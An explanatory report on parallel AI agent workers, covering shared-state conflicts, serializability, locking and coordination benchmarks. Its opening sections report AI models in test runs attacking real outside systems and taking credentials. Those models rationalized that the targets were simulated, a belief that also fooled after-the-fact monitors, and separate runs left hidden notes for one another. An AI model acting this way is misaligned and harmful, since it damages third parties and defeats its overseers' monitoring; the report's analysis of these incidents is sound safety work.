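Four of the six runs attacked the same organization, took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another run affected 15 outside systems, including one at a security company that the model had not set out to attack. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its report had detected anything. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts after scoring the runs, as it reasonably could with pure computation, the damage would have remained and Anthropic would have lost its own evidence of it.

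Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. There are several reasons not to treat this rate as the risk of a single run and put it into the formula for the chance of harm across many branches.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that the first search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. That is roughly 3,000 times lower than the earlier rate, but only because the larger total includes many runs in which the model had no comparable opportunity or reason to attack anything.

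The seven runs were not independent. Four were attempts at the same test, with the same setup flaw and the same real target, so fixing that test beforehand would have prevented more than half of the cases. One partner built the environments for all seven. The conditions were also unusual, because the models were told to attack and ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's public products.

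It would be most useful for an operator to know how likely a worker is to cause harm when it is in a badly sealed environment with a task it cannot solve legitimately. Anthropic tested models in a simulation of this kind. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved in the incidents, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Anthropic reports a rate of roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If runs were independent, ten runs at 30% would have a 97% chance of at least one harmful action. At a rate of one in 23,500, the chance would be about 0.04%.

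The 30% may not carry over to real systems, because the environment was a simulation and the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that it was. But the gap between the two results is so large that an average over all past runs is a poor predictor of the next ten, since most of the risk depends on whether those ten have a way out.

A single good outcome is weak evidence too. An internal research model in the July report broke into a real system but stopped by itself when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later reran the model from points in that transcript, and in most of the reruns the model continued the attack. The company therefore thinks the original ending may have been luck.

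### Purity depends on the worker and its environment

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had been told that they had no internet access and appeared to take the real systems for part of the exercise. In September, it concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased toward believing the systems were part of the exercise, despite considerable evidence against it. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model's actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

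The company still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The two explanations are compatible, because an open connection made side effects possible and the models' behavior determined how harmful they were. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took unauthorized actions.

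Large numbers of test runs don't necessarily lead to agents hacking third parties. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reported no evidence of such hacking after an initial scan of its own evaluations. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

In each of Anthropic's runs, one instance of Claude worked alone and did not try to coordinate with others. The incidents are therefore evidence that a run's effects can remain after the run is discarded, but not that workers interfere with one another. By contrast, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI runs that were supposed to be separate left notes for one another in a shared service. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts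 the number of agents involved at about 1,200 over one week in July.

Whether sampling has side effects depends on what the workers can reach. The same model with the same prompt does pure computation in a sealed container but can have side effects in one with an open connection. Even containers sealed off from the internet can allow side effects if the workers can all write to the same service. In the math competition, the vote would have worked just as well without a sandbox, but cancelling attempts might not have been safe.

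An operator also can't establish that tool calls leave no trace by asking the workers or reading their reasoning. When Anthropic tested whether monitoring systems would have caught its incidents, it found that monitors reading the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The company's newer monitors, which can block actions during a run, reliably caught such behavior. In its July report, Anthropic named a simpler precaution that could have exposed the problem sooner: testing every possible route to the internet before the first run.

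## How parallel workers conflict over shared state

Parallel workers can spoil one another's work even if each does its own job properly. This happens through *shared state*, meaning files, databases, accounts or live systems that more than one worker can read or change. Database engineers have dealt with such conflicts for decades, and much of their theory applies to AI workers, though their usual remedies apply less well.

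### Lost updates

Suppose a stock list shows 100 units of a product. Worker A has to record a delivery of 30 units and worker B a delivery of 20, so the list should end at 150.

| Step | Tool call | Stock list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads the stock and gets 100 | 100 |
| 2 | B reads the stock and gets 100 | 100 |
| 3 | B writes 100 + 20 | 120 |
| 4 | A writes 100 + 30 | 130 |

The list no longer includes B's delivery. Programmers call this a *lost update*. The figures follow an example in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995). Both workers saw their writes succeed, so both will report success. A single worker recording the deliveries in turn would have read 120 before adding 30.

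A tool that adds 20 units in one step, without a separate read, would have kept both deliveries. But adding is not idempotent, so this design can be worse when a single worker retries, because it may count the same delivery twice.

Programming agents lose updates when they write to the same file. In an experiment in *Aegis OS* (2026), three agents each changed the same version of a file, and the last one to write overwrote the others, so only one of the three features remained. In another test, two agents changed the same fee calculation in conflicting ways. When they wrote directly, the conflict went undetected in all ten trials. *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a case from ordinary work in which two instances of Claude Code each created a numbered file of database changes and both picked the number 267. The second file silently replaced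 the first, even though the instances were working in separate copies of the project.

### Stale reads

A stale read can cause a conflict even when only one worker changes the shared state, whereas a lost update requires two. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a worker that reads utils.py and starts writing a program that uses one of its functions, f_A. Meanwhile, another worker renames the function to func_A, so the first worker's program calls a function that no longer exists.

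Slow reasoning makes a worker much more likely to act on an old version of shared state. According to Yang and colleagues, a model reasons for seconds to minutes, while a simple tool call takes milliseconds. Suppose other workers change a file at random moments, once every ten minutes on average. An ordinary program that reads the file and acts 10 milliseconds later has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of acting on an old version. A worker that reasons for two minutes between reading and acting has about an 18% chance.

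The old value also stays in the worker's conversation. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the worker keeps treating that value as current until it rereads the file or receives a message about the change. A worker that read a file at the start of an hour-long job may end up relying on an hour-old version.

### Conditions for safe parallel work

Bernstein (1966), in *Analysis of Programs for Parallel Processing*, set out conditions under which two parts of a program can run in parallel and still produce the same results. (This is not the Bernstein who co-wrote the 1995 database paper.) Let R(P) be everything that task P reads and W(P) everything it writes. Tasks P and Q are safe to run in parallel if:

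- W(P) and W(Q) have nothing in common;
- W(P) and R(Q) have nothing in common;
- R(P) and W(Q) have nothing in common.

In other words, neither task writes anything that the other reads or writes, though both may read the same things. Parallel samples without side effects always meet these conditions because they write nothing. The two stock workers break all three. In the renamed function example, the workers break only one, because one wrote what the other had read.

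Tasks that break the conditions can still turn out fine. Course notes from Temple University's *CIS 4307* call the conditions too demanding, because most programs that run in parallel need to share data. AI workers have even more trouble meeting them, because they may search an entire codebase before changing one file. After such a search, any edit by another worker, even a corrected typo in a comment, breaks the conditions.

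*Serializability* is a looser standard. A parallel run is serializable if its outcome equals that of running the same workers one after another in some order. Berenson and colleagues define it with a graph that has one point for each worker. The graph has an arrow from A to B if A reads or writes an item, B later reads or writes the same item, and at least one of these actions is a write. The run is serializable if some one-at-a-time run would have the same arrows. This is possible only if the arrows form no loop, because a loop through A and B would require each to finish before the other starts.

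In the stock example, A read the figure before B changed it, which gives an arrow from A to B. B changed it before A did, which gives an arrow from B to A. The two arrows form a loop, so the run is not serializable. The graph test is slightly stricter than necessary. If a third worker had counted the shelves afterwards and overwritten the figure, the graph would still contain the loop, but the loop would not have affected the final list.

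Serializability would also prevent the ten duplicate flight bookings if each worker first checks for an existing booking. Workers that never check would make ten bookings even if they ran one after another, so their parallel run counts as serializable.

### A measured conflict on a Kubernetes cluster

Lyu and colleagues recorded a conflict between two AI workers on a live system run by Kubernetes, widely used software for managing programs across many computers. Each Kubernetes "deployment" runs copies of a packaged program called an image. A faulty update had put the wrong image on the geo, profile and reservation deployments. One worker had to find and repair every affected deployment. The other had to prepare a "canary" for geo, a trial deployment that copies geo's current image and later receives a small share of real traffic.

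| Time | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The faulty update takes effect | Three deployments have the bad image |
| Before 4.5 s | The repair worker lists all deployments | It plans to fix those three |
| 4.5 s | The canary worker reads geo's image | It gets the bad image |
| 6.1 s | The canary worker creates geo-canary | A fourth deployment has the bad image, and the repair worker's list is out of date |
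| 8.2 s | The repair worker fixes its three deployments | The canary worker's reading of geo is out of date |

Both workers reported success. The canary still had the bad image, but it was not yet running any copies, so it set off no alarm. The fault would have shown up only at the next release, when the canary received real traffic.

No serial order leads to this state. If the repair worker had gone first, the canary would have copied the repaired image. If the canary worker had gone first, the repair worker would have found and fixed four faulty deployments. The graph shows this conflict as a loop of two arrows, because the canary worker read geo's image before the repair worker changed it, and the repair worker read the list of deployments before the canary worker added to it.

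Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have acted no differently, because every step was correct when the worker took it. This is convincing for the events in the table, but less so for what came next. The repair worker's closing check listed the new canary, but the worker decided that the canary was not part of the incident. A more thorough worker might have looked at the canary's image. Better models could catch some conflicts after they happen, if they have reason to check the right resource.

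### Why dividing up the writes does not prevent it

A common precaution is to give each worker separate things to change. Claude Code's agent teams, for example, get instructions to work on separate sets of files. In the Kubernetes case, the writes were already separate, since the repair worker changed geo, profile and reservation, and the canary worker changed only geo-canary. That satisfies the first of Bernstein's conditions, but each worker had read something that the other then changed.

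Databases have the same problem. Berenson and colleagues describe a bank that lets one of a couple's joint accounts go below zero as long as the total does not. Suppose two accounts hold $50 each, and two workers both see a total of $100. Each then withdraws $90 from a different account. Either withdrawal alone would leave a total of $10, but together they leave the couple $80 in debt.

A better plan would also account for what each worker reads. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tested this with one worker that renamed an invoice field and changed its unit from dollars to cents, and another that wrote code using the field. They edited different files, which merged without a text conflict. With Claude Opus 4.8, the combined program was wrong in all 15 runs without a plan, but all 15 runs succeeded when a plan described the new field to the second worker and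 applied the first worker's change first. However, the planner had to know in advance which worker would change the field and which would depend on it, and Muku supplied this information by hand.

Nikolaev (2026), in *Claim Plane*, had a model predict the changes instead. The study covered 30 pairs of programming features, half of them labeled as conflicting in a benchmark, with three runs per pair. On the conflicting pairs, both features worked in 6.7% of runs when the workers acted in parallel and in 60% when they acted one after the other. On the remaining pairs, the rate was 40% either way. The figures are rough because the pairs came from only seven programming tasks, but they are strong evidence that acting in parallel can be worse than doing the same work in sequence, since both arrangements used the same model and tasks.

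The predictions were of limited use. When the software allowed parallel work only for pairs whose predicted changes did not overlap, it matched the 60%, but by running 87 of 90 cases in sequence, including almost all of those labeled safe. A more permissive version stopped 46 of 90 runs because a worker tried to edit something outside its predicted area. In 45 of these, the prediction had named the right file but the wrong part of it.

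### Why conflicts grow faster than the number of workers

Any two workers can conflict, and N workers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. In the table, each pair has an assumed 2% chance of a conflict, and the last column is calculated as if pairs were independent.

| Workers | Pairs | Expected conflicts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.9 | 60% |
| 20 | 190 | 3.8 | 98% |
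| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | over 99.9% |

Going from 10 to 20 workers doubles the expected number of wrong charges that workers make independently, but roughly quadruples the expected number of conflicts between workers. Pure samples don't conflict, however many there are.

A standard database model leads to the same growth. *The Dangers of Replication and a Solution*, by Gray, Helland and colleagues, puts the chance that a transaction (a group of reads and writes that belong together) has to wait for another at about T × A² / (2D), where T is the number of transactions running at once, A is the number of records each one updates, and D is the number of records in the database. Since each of the T transactions has a chance of waiting proportional to T, the total number of waits grows with T². Tripling A makes a transaction nine times as likely to wait, as long as the chance stays small, so long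 tasks that change many things are especially likely to be held up.

The 2% is only an illustration, and real rates can be much higher. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a collection of 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) by AI agents, of which 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's. Text conflicts occurred in 19.8% of 601 sampled pairs of pull requests from the same kind of agent, and in 41.7% of 115 pairs from different kinds. The sample deliberately included many mixed pairs, so neither figure is a general rate, and a comparison within the same projects was inconclusive about whether mixing agents makes conflicts more likely. Comparing text also misses conflicts such as the renamed invoice field.

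The number of conflicting pairs can overstate the number of repairs. When Muku simulated N workers that all rewrote one file, N − 1 merges failed, because the first change merged cleanly and each later one failed once. Ten workers therefore needed nine repairs, although all 45 pairs conflicted. If each pair has a 2% chance of conflicting, the difference is small for 10 or 20 workers, but among 100 workers about 57 would conflict with an earlier one, compared with 99 conflicting pairs.

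The number of conflicts also depends on whether adding workers adds work. Suppose ten workers each change 5 files chosen at random from 1,250. Each pair has roughly a 2% chance of overlapping, so the expected number of conflicts is about 0.9. If an orchestrator divides the same job among 20 workers, each changes 2.5 files on average. The chance per pair falls to about 0.5%, and the expected number of conflicts stays close to 0.9. Splitting a fixed job among more workers therefore need not cause more overlapping writes. It can still cause more stale reads, because each worker may have to read much of the codebase to do even a small part. In sampling, by contrast, every extra worker attempts the whole task and probably changes the same files as the others, so nearly every pair conflicts if they share one workspace.

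### Locking and optimistic retry

Databases enforce serializability mainly in two ways. With *locking*, a transaction reserves each item before using it. Several transactions may hold a read lock on the same item, but a write lock excludes all others. Berenson and colleagues cite a theorem that locking guarantees serializable results if every transaction locks whatever it reads or writes and takes no new locks after releasing one. With *optimistic* control, transactions run without locks and keep their changes in a private area. When a transaction finishes, the database checks whether another transaction has changed what it read. If so, the database discards the work and restarts the transaction.

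Locking and optimistic methods both work well when a transaction takes milliseconds, because waiting or starting over takes very little time. If a worker reasons for minutes, a lock can hold up the others for minutes, and a retry throws away minutes of paid computation. Berenson and colleagues suspected in 1995 that an optimistic method would work poorly for long-running updates that compete with short ones.

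Lyu and colleagues ran the Kubernetes case with both methods. Doing the two jobs one after the other took 50.2 seconds. With locking, both workers began by reading widely, so they held many read locks. The canary worker then needed to create a deployment, but the repair worker's lock covered the whole list of deployments, including ones that did not exist yet. The repair worker needed to change geo, on which the canary worker held a read lock. Each was now waiting for the other, which is called a *deadlock*. The system cancelled the canary worker's job and restarted it, but the new attempt had to wait until the repair was complete, and the whole run took 53.1 seconds.

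With optimistic control, the canary worker finished its job before the check failed. It had read the entire cluster at the start, so each of the three repairs counted as a change to something it had read. The system discarded about 32 seconds of work, most of which was still valid, and the run took 63.7 seconds.

Optimistic control also requires a private area for unfinished changes. A live cluster has none, so a worker has to create a new deployment on the cluster before it can see whether the deployment works. Locking has a similar problem when the system cancels a job, because the system then has to undo changes that have already taken effect.

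Retrying a single write wastes less work than restarting a whole task. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that gives every file a version number and checks it at each write. If a file has changed since the worker read it, the system rejects the write and sends back the file's current content and a list of what changed. The worker can then adjust its plan without starting over. Such checks depend on knowing what the worker has read. *S-Bus* (2026) reconstructs this from network traffic, but could observe only 26.1% of reads on one set of tasks.

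### Notification and repair

Lyu and colleagues' system, CoAgent, uses the fact that a worker, unlike a database transaction, can judge whether a change matters to its plan. If the change matters, the worker can redo only the part that depended on the old value.

Before the workers start, CoAgent ranks them, for example, with the repair worker first and the canary worker second. They then run at the same time, but the outcome must match what they would have produced by running one at a time in that order. Each tool declares what it reads and writes. When a higher-ranked worker changes something that a lower-ranked one has already read, CoAgent adds a message with the new value to the lower-ranked worker's conversation. That worker decides whether any of its work relied on the old value and corrects that work if necessary. Messages never go up the ranking. If the repair worker reads something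 that the canary worker has changed, CoAgent gives it the value without that change, from a stored copy if possible.

In CoAgent's run of the Kubernetes case, the repair worker fixed geo at 15.7 seconds. The canary worker received a message, reread geo's image and corrected the canary with one command, keeping the rest of the deployment. The correction came 6.4 seconds after the repair, and neither worker had to wait.

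The ranking keeps workers from correcting each other forever. Suppose x and y are both 16, one worker has to set x to half of y, and the other has to set y to half of x. Both read 16 and write 8. If each then learned of the other's change, both would write 4, then 2, and so on. With a ranking, only the second worker gets a message about the other's change. It changes y to 4 and stops, so the result is x = 8 and y = 4, as if the workers had taken turns.

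Writes can also arrive in the wrong order. If the second worker has already changed an item when the first one writes to it, CoAgent undoes the second worker's change, applies the first worker's, and then reapplies the second worker's. If the second change replaces the old value entirely, CoAgent leaves the item alone, since the first worker's value would have been overwritten anyway. Tools that write therefore need a prepared way to undo their effects. A tool without one, such as one that sends email, has to wait until all higher-ranked workers have finished.

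How specific a warning is probably matters a great deal. Muku also warned workers, but only that a teammate might be editing a certain file. In the invoice experiment, these warnings did not rescue a single run. CoAgent's messages include the item's name and new value. The two experiments differ in other ways, including when the warnings arrived, so they do not isolate the effect of the wording.

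### Results and assumptions

Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on ten workloads, each with two workers competing over the same data. Half came from a simulated office and half from repair tasks on a live Kubernetes system. They ran each method ten times on each workload, using DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model.

| Method | Kubernetes case | Average speed over ten workloads |
|---|---|---|
| One worker after the other | 50.2 s | 1× |
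| No coordination | 31.8 s, wrong result | about 1.5× |
| Locking | 53.1 s | 1.04× |
| Optimistic retry | 63.7 s | 0.93× |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | 1.4× |

Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended in a state that some serial order could have produced. Locking and optimistic control, which retries work after a conflict, were far more accurate but saved almost no time. Locking caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial, while optimistic control caused 0.95 restarts per trial and used 1.83 times as many tokens as serial runs. CoAgent came within 5% of the correctness of serial runs and used 1.15 times as many tokens as they did.

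The 13% shows how rarely two workers avoid an error by luck when their tasks conflict. It doesn't estimate how often parallel workers succeed in practice, because the researchers wrote the second task in each workload to conflict with the first.

CoAgent guarantees serializable results only if notified workers judge correctly whether a change affects them and then repair the right things. In five of the 100 trials, a worker misjudged whether a change affected it. Every workload had only two workers, and larger groups would send more messages. If workers misjudge 5% of messages and each conflict produces one message, ten workers with a 2% chance of conflict per pair would average 0.9 conflicts per run, of which about 0.045 would go unrepaired. If all 45 pairs conflicted, an average of more than two conflicts would go unrepaired.

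CoAgent also assumes that every action goes through a tool that correctly declares what it reads and writes. Ordinary shell commands have no such declarations, so CoAgent uses a separate model to turn them into tools that do. That model can inspect the system but not change it. Over 71 Kubernetes tasks, it built 25 tools, and all 12 that made changes came with a way to undo them. As with Atomix, a wrong declaration would defeat the protection, because CoAgent relies on the declarations to determine which workers to notify.

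Finally, CoAgent assumes that every worker would succeed if the workers ran one at a time, in any order. If one worker is told to shut down a service and another is told to expand it, at least one will fail whichever goes first. Lyu and colleagues class this as a fault in the tasks, which controlling the timing can't fix.

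## How parallel workers make incompatible decisions

Two parallel workers can produce parts that don't fit together even if neither touches anything the other has read or changed. To build almost anything, a worker has to settle questions that its instructions leave open, such as how to store a date. If another worker settles the same question differently at the same time, locks and checks for stale reads won't catch the mismatch.

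### Choices that no lock protects

Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, gave a well-known example in its June 2025 post *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. An orchestrator has to copy Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. It asks one worker to build the background, including the pipes and their hitboxes (the areas where contact counts as a collision), and another to build the bird. According to *Cognition / Devin*, the first worker misreads its task and builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros. In the version that Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan told in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), the second worker makes a bird that belongs in a different game.

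Floyd notes in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* that parallel workers also fail, though less visibly, when both see the user's full request. Yan explains that workers who can't see each other's progress still choose different styles, call different programming interfaces or write the same code twice.

These two workers satisfy all of Bernstein's conditions for safe parallel work, because they write separate files and neither reads the other's. Their run is also serializable. Running them one after the other would help only if the second worker looked at what the first had made.

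Some mismatches are visible in the code. In an example from *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents write parts of the same Python class. One uses lists for students, courses and scores, and the other uses dictionaries, which store each entry under a key. A program that compared the two versions before the merge found all three mismatches. It also reported that one agent's code appends students to the list, an operation dictionaries don't support.

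*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) sorts conflicts by when they are found. A textual conflict stops the merge. A build conflict doesn't stop the merge, but the combined program fails to compile or fails an automated check of its code. A semantic conflict causes neither problem, but parts of the program rely on contradictory assumptions. Tests can expose some semantic conflicts, but few developers would write a test for whether a game's bird and pipes match.

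Larger jobs leave more questions open. Suppose two workers have to agree on k questions, and their choices on each question match with probability m, independently of the other questions. All their choices then match with probability m^k. If m = 0.9, this probability is 35% for ten questions and 12% for twenty.

Copies of one model probably make the same choice more often than two people would. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game at the same moment, 18 of which named their separate code branches "mvp-game-loop". At least 35% of the possible pairs of agents chose the same name. Such similarity helps when workers need a common convention, but it causes collisions when they need different names, as they did here.

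### Cognition and Anthropic in 2025

Cognition's post drew two rules from such failures. Workers should see the full record of one another's work, and developers should remember that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results", as quoted in LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* (2025). Yan recommended having workers take turns, with each seeing everything done before. But the record eventually outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once, so Cognition trained a separate model to pick out what to keep.

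The day after Cognition's post, Anthropic published an account of its Claude Research product (quoted at length in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system*). A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 divided each question among parallel workers running Claude Sonnet 4. This system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. For example, it found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent failed after a series of slow searches. Running three to five workers at once, each making several tool calls in parallel, cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

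Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, token use explained about 80% of the differences in performance in Anthropic's tests. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from reading more rather than from dividing up the reading. Anthropic says that dividing the work makes the extra reading possible, because each worker has its own limit on how much text it can take in.

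The two companies were mostly describing different kinds of work. A company's board has the same members whichever worker looks them up, so one worker's findings don't restrict another's. But each worker on the game makes decisions that the other parts must fit. LangChain distinguishes between reading and writing tasks, and notes that Anthropic had a single agent write the final report. Anthropic also warned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time.

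A later Anthropic experiment fits this division. A group of 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and shared their findings on a forum. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents, and within those areas the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Sharing did no damage because an agent that missed a flaw didn't disrupt the other agents' searches.

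Cognition wanted workers to share all their context, whereas Anthropic's design benefited from keeping each worker's reading separate. It is also unclear how much work resembles the board search and how much resembles the game. Epoch AI calls this an open problem, but believes most economically relevant tasks can be split into parts that need little shared context.

### Cognition's revision

Cognition (2026) announced Yan's follow-up, *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*, on April 22, 2026. Cognition's blog now endorses a narrower class of system in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", so many agents may advise but only one makes changes.

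ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes how Cognition applies this *single-writer rule*. After Devin writes a change, a second agent reviews it and finds an average of two bugs, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer starts without Devin's record of the job so that a long history doesn't distract it and it questions choices that Devin took for granted. Devin then decides which of the reviewer's objections to act on, based on what it knows of the user's wishes. Cognition has thus kept its warning about conflicting decisions but relaxed its advice to share all context.

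In another arrangement, a small, fast model does the writing and queries a stronger model for advice. Cognition's first attempt had disappointing results because its SWE-1.5 model was poor at identifying when to send a query and what to include in it. The arrangement worked better when both models were strong.

In practice, the rule allows one writer per copy of the project. Cognition also sells a system that works this way. According to its *Devin Can Now Manage a Team of Devins*, one Devin can divide a large job among several others that work in parallel. Each runs commands and tests its changes on a separate virtual machine, while the coordinator assigns the work and resolves conflicts. Separate machines keep workers from overwriting each other's files, but two workers can still make incompatible choices. ZenML lists as unsolved the related problem of how a worker that discovers something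 important can get the others to change their work.

### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) measured how well pairs of agents build parts that have to fit together. The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent in a pair adds a different feature to its own copy of the code, and the two can message each other. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The researchers checked that the two features could coexist, but their own separate solutions conflicted in 77.3% of tasks.

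With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of agents succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of one agent building both features. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one failure, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use.

Early messages helped most with merge conflicts, which occurred in 29.4% of runs in which the first turn included a plan and 51.5% of the others. But when Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand, they attributed 42% to an agent that had been told its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In another 32%, an agent broke a promise. Cognition's explanation that workers lack one another's context therefore covers only part of the problem.

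In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each agent adds a feature that has to work. If features failed independently, the two-agent rate would imply about 57% success with three agents and 47% with four. The measured rates are well below these estimates, though the tasks came from only three groups of related features.

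### The October and November 2026 studies

In October 2026, Muku ran the invoice experiment with two models besides Claude Opus 4.8. In this experiment, one worker renames a field and changes its unit while another writes code that uses it. Without a plan, both Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, and OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex failed every run, as Opus did. With a plan, GPT-5-Codex succeeded in all five runs and Haiku in three.

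Muku also had two, four or eight workers write code that used the changed field, with three runs for each group size. The workers all used the old field when they had no plan and the new one when they had a plan, so writing in parallel caused no mismatch once they knew what had been decided.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) studies two developers who give separate requests to their own agents. Neither agent initially sees the other's request. In "complementary" tasks, the two parts have to share an interface, so they won't fit together if, for example, one agent writes a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. In "contradictory" tasks, both requests change the same code, as when one developer wants sorting to ignore capitalization and the other wants descending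 order. One program can satisfy both requests, but simply combining two separate solutions fails.

The researchers tested Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. They also tested three open-weight models (GLM 5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash Next) on a larger set of 155 tasks in both Claude Code and Codex. The table gives the share of tasks in which the final code satisfied both requests, with the open models' results averaged.

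| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Two at once, told that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Two at once, exchanging messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
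| Two at once, announcing and reconciling each change | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
| Two at once, exchanging messages and knowing both requests | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

The scoring favored the parallel pairs, because the researchers tried three ways of merging each pair's work and counted a success if any merged version passed. Pairs of Opus 4.8 agents still succeeded on only 38% of contradictory tasks, even when each agent could check its work against the tests for its own request. A single agent with all the tests succeeded on 98%. These figures don't show how often parallel work fails in practice, because the researchers selected tasks that require coordination.

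Opus 4.8 agents usually discussed the right subject in their messages, and most conversations reached a concrete agreement. But agents left about a third of messages unread and read fewer than a quarter before their first edit. In most failures on contradictory tasks, each half passed its own tests but no merge worked. In about half of the failures on complementary tasks, the halves merged cleanly but did not match on a name, a function's inputs or the form of the data.

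All three studies kept the agents' changes in separate copies until the merge, so a failed pair did no lasting damage. The incompatibility came from delegation and would have appeared even if the agents had only returned code as text. Sampling avoids it because the orchestrator keeps one complete program, so one attempt can use lists and another dictionaries without conflict. Side effects make incompatible decisions more dangerous because the decisions take effect before anyone compares them. If one worker stores a $25 invoice as 2,500 cents in a live system and another worker's code reads the figure as dollars, the customer may be billed $2,500.

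### Whether newer models narrow the gap

January's CooperBench and the November study used different tasks, so comparing their results would not show a trend. Within the November study, a higher score with one agent did not ensure a higher score with two. On contradictory tasks, GLM 5.3 Flash in Claude Code had the highest single-agent score of the six open-model combinations, 71%, but succeeded on only 16% when two agents worked unaware of each other.

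Muku concludes that coordination did not become less useful as models improved. His experiment supports this only for information that a worker cannot get by itself. No model can guess a field's new name and unit from an old copy of the code, but a stronger model might ask before relying on that copy.

Anthropic found clearer changes between generations when it had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. In the 80-agent runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but most were never merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files.

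The games were poor whichever model built them, so a high merge rate did not mean that the finished game was good. Newer models seem better at avoiding file conflicts, but there is little evidence yet that they make compatible design decisions without help. Neither Muku nor Mediratta and colleagues tested a Claude model newer than Opus 4.8, so the newest ones may do better.

### What the single-writer rule prevents and costs

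If only one worker writes the code, two workers can't settle the same question differently in it. The writer can still contradict itself, especially on a long job where its early decisions have dropped out of its context, and it can also write bad code. In the November study, a single Opus 4.8 agent failed 38% of contradictory tasks, almost always because its code did not meet the requirements.

Letting several workers write in turn offers weaker protection. On contradictory tasks, the second agent overwrote much of the first one's work in 23% of hand-offs. When this happened, the tests for the first agent's request passed in 37% of runs, compared with 73% otherwise. Showing agents the history of earlier edits made overwriting more common, apparently because they mistook those edits for failed attempts at their own task. This shows that partial context can make things worse. It doesn't refute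 Cognition's advice to share the full record, since a list of edits omits the request that explains them.

The rule's main drawback is that jobs take longer. Suppose reading makes up a share r of a job and N workers split it evenly, while one worker does everything else. Ignoring time spent on coordination, the job runs 1 / ((1 − r) + r/N) times as fast as with one worker. With five workers, a job that is 80% reading runs 2.8 times as fast, but one that is 20% reading runs only 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's 90% time saving is possible only if at least 90% of the work can run in parallel, which is plausible for research but not for most programming.

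In the November study, two Opus 4.8 agents on contradictory tasks used about 1.2 times as many tokens as a single agent, whether they worked in turn or at once. Since parallel pairs succeeded much less often, they used about as many tokens per success as 7.3 single-agent runs, compared with 2.2 for pairs working in turn. Repairing the failures would also use up some of the time saved by working in parallel.

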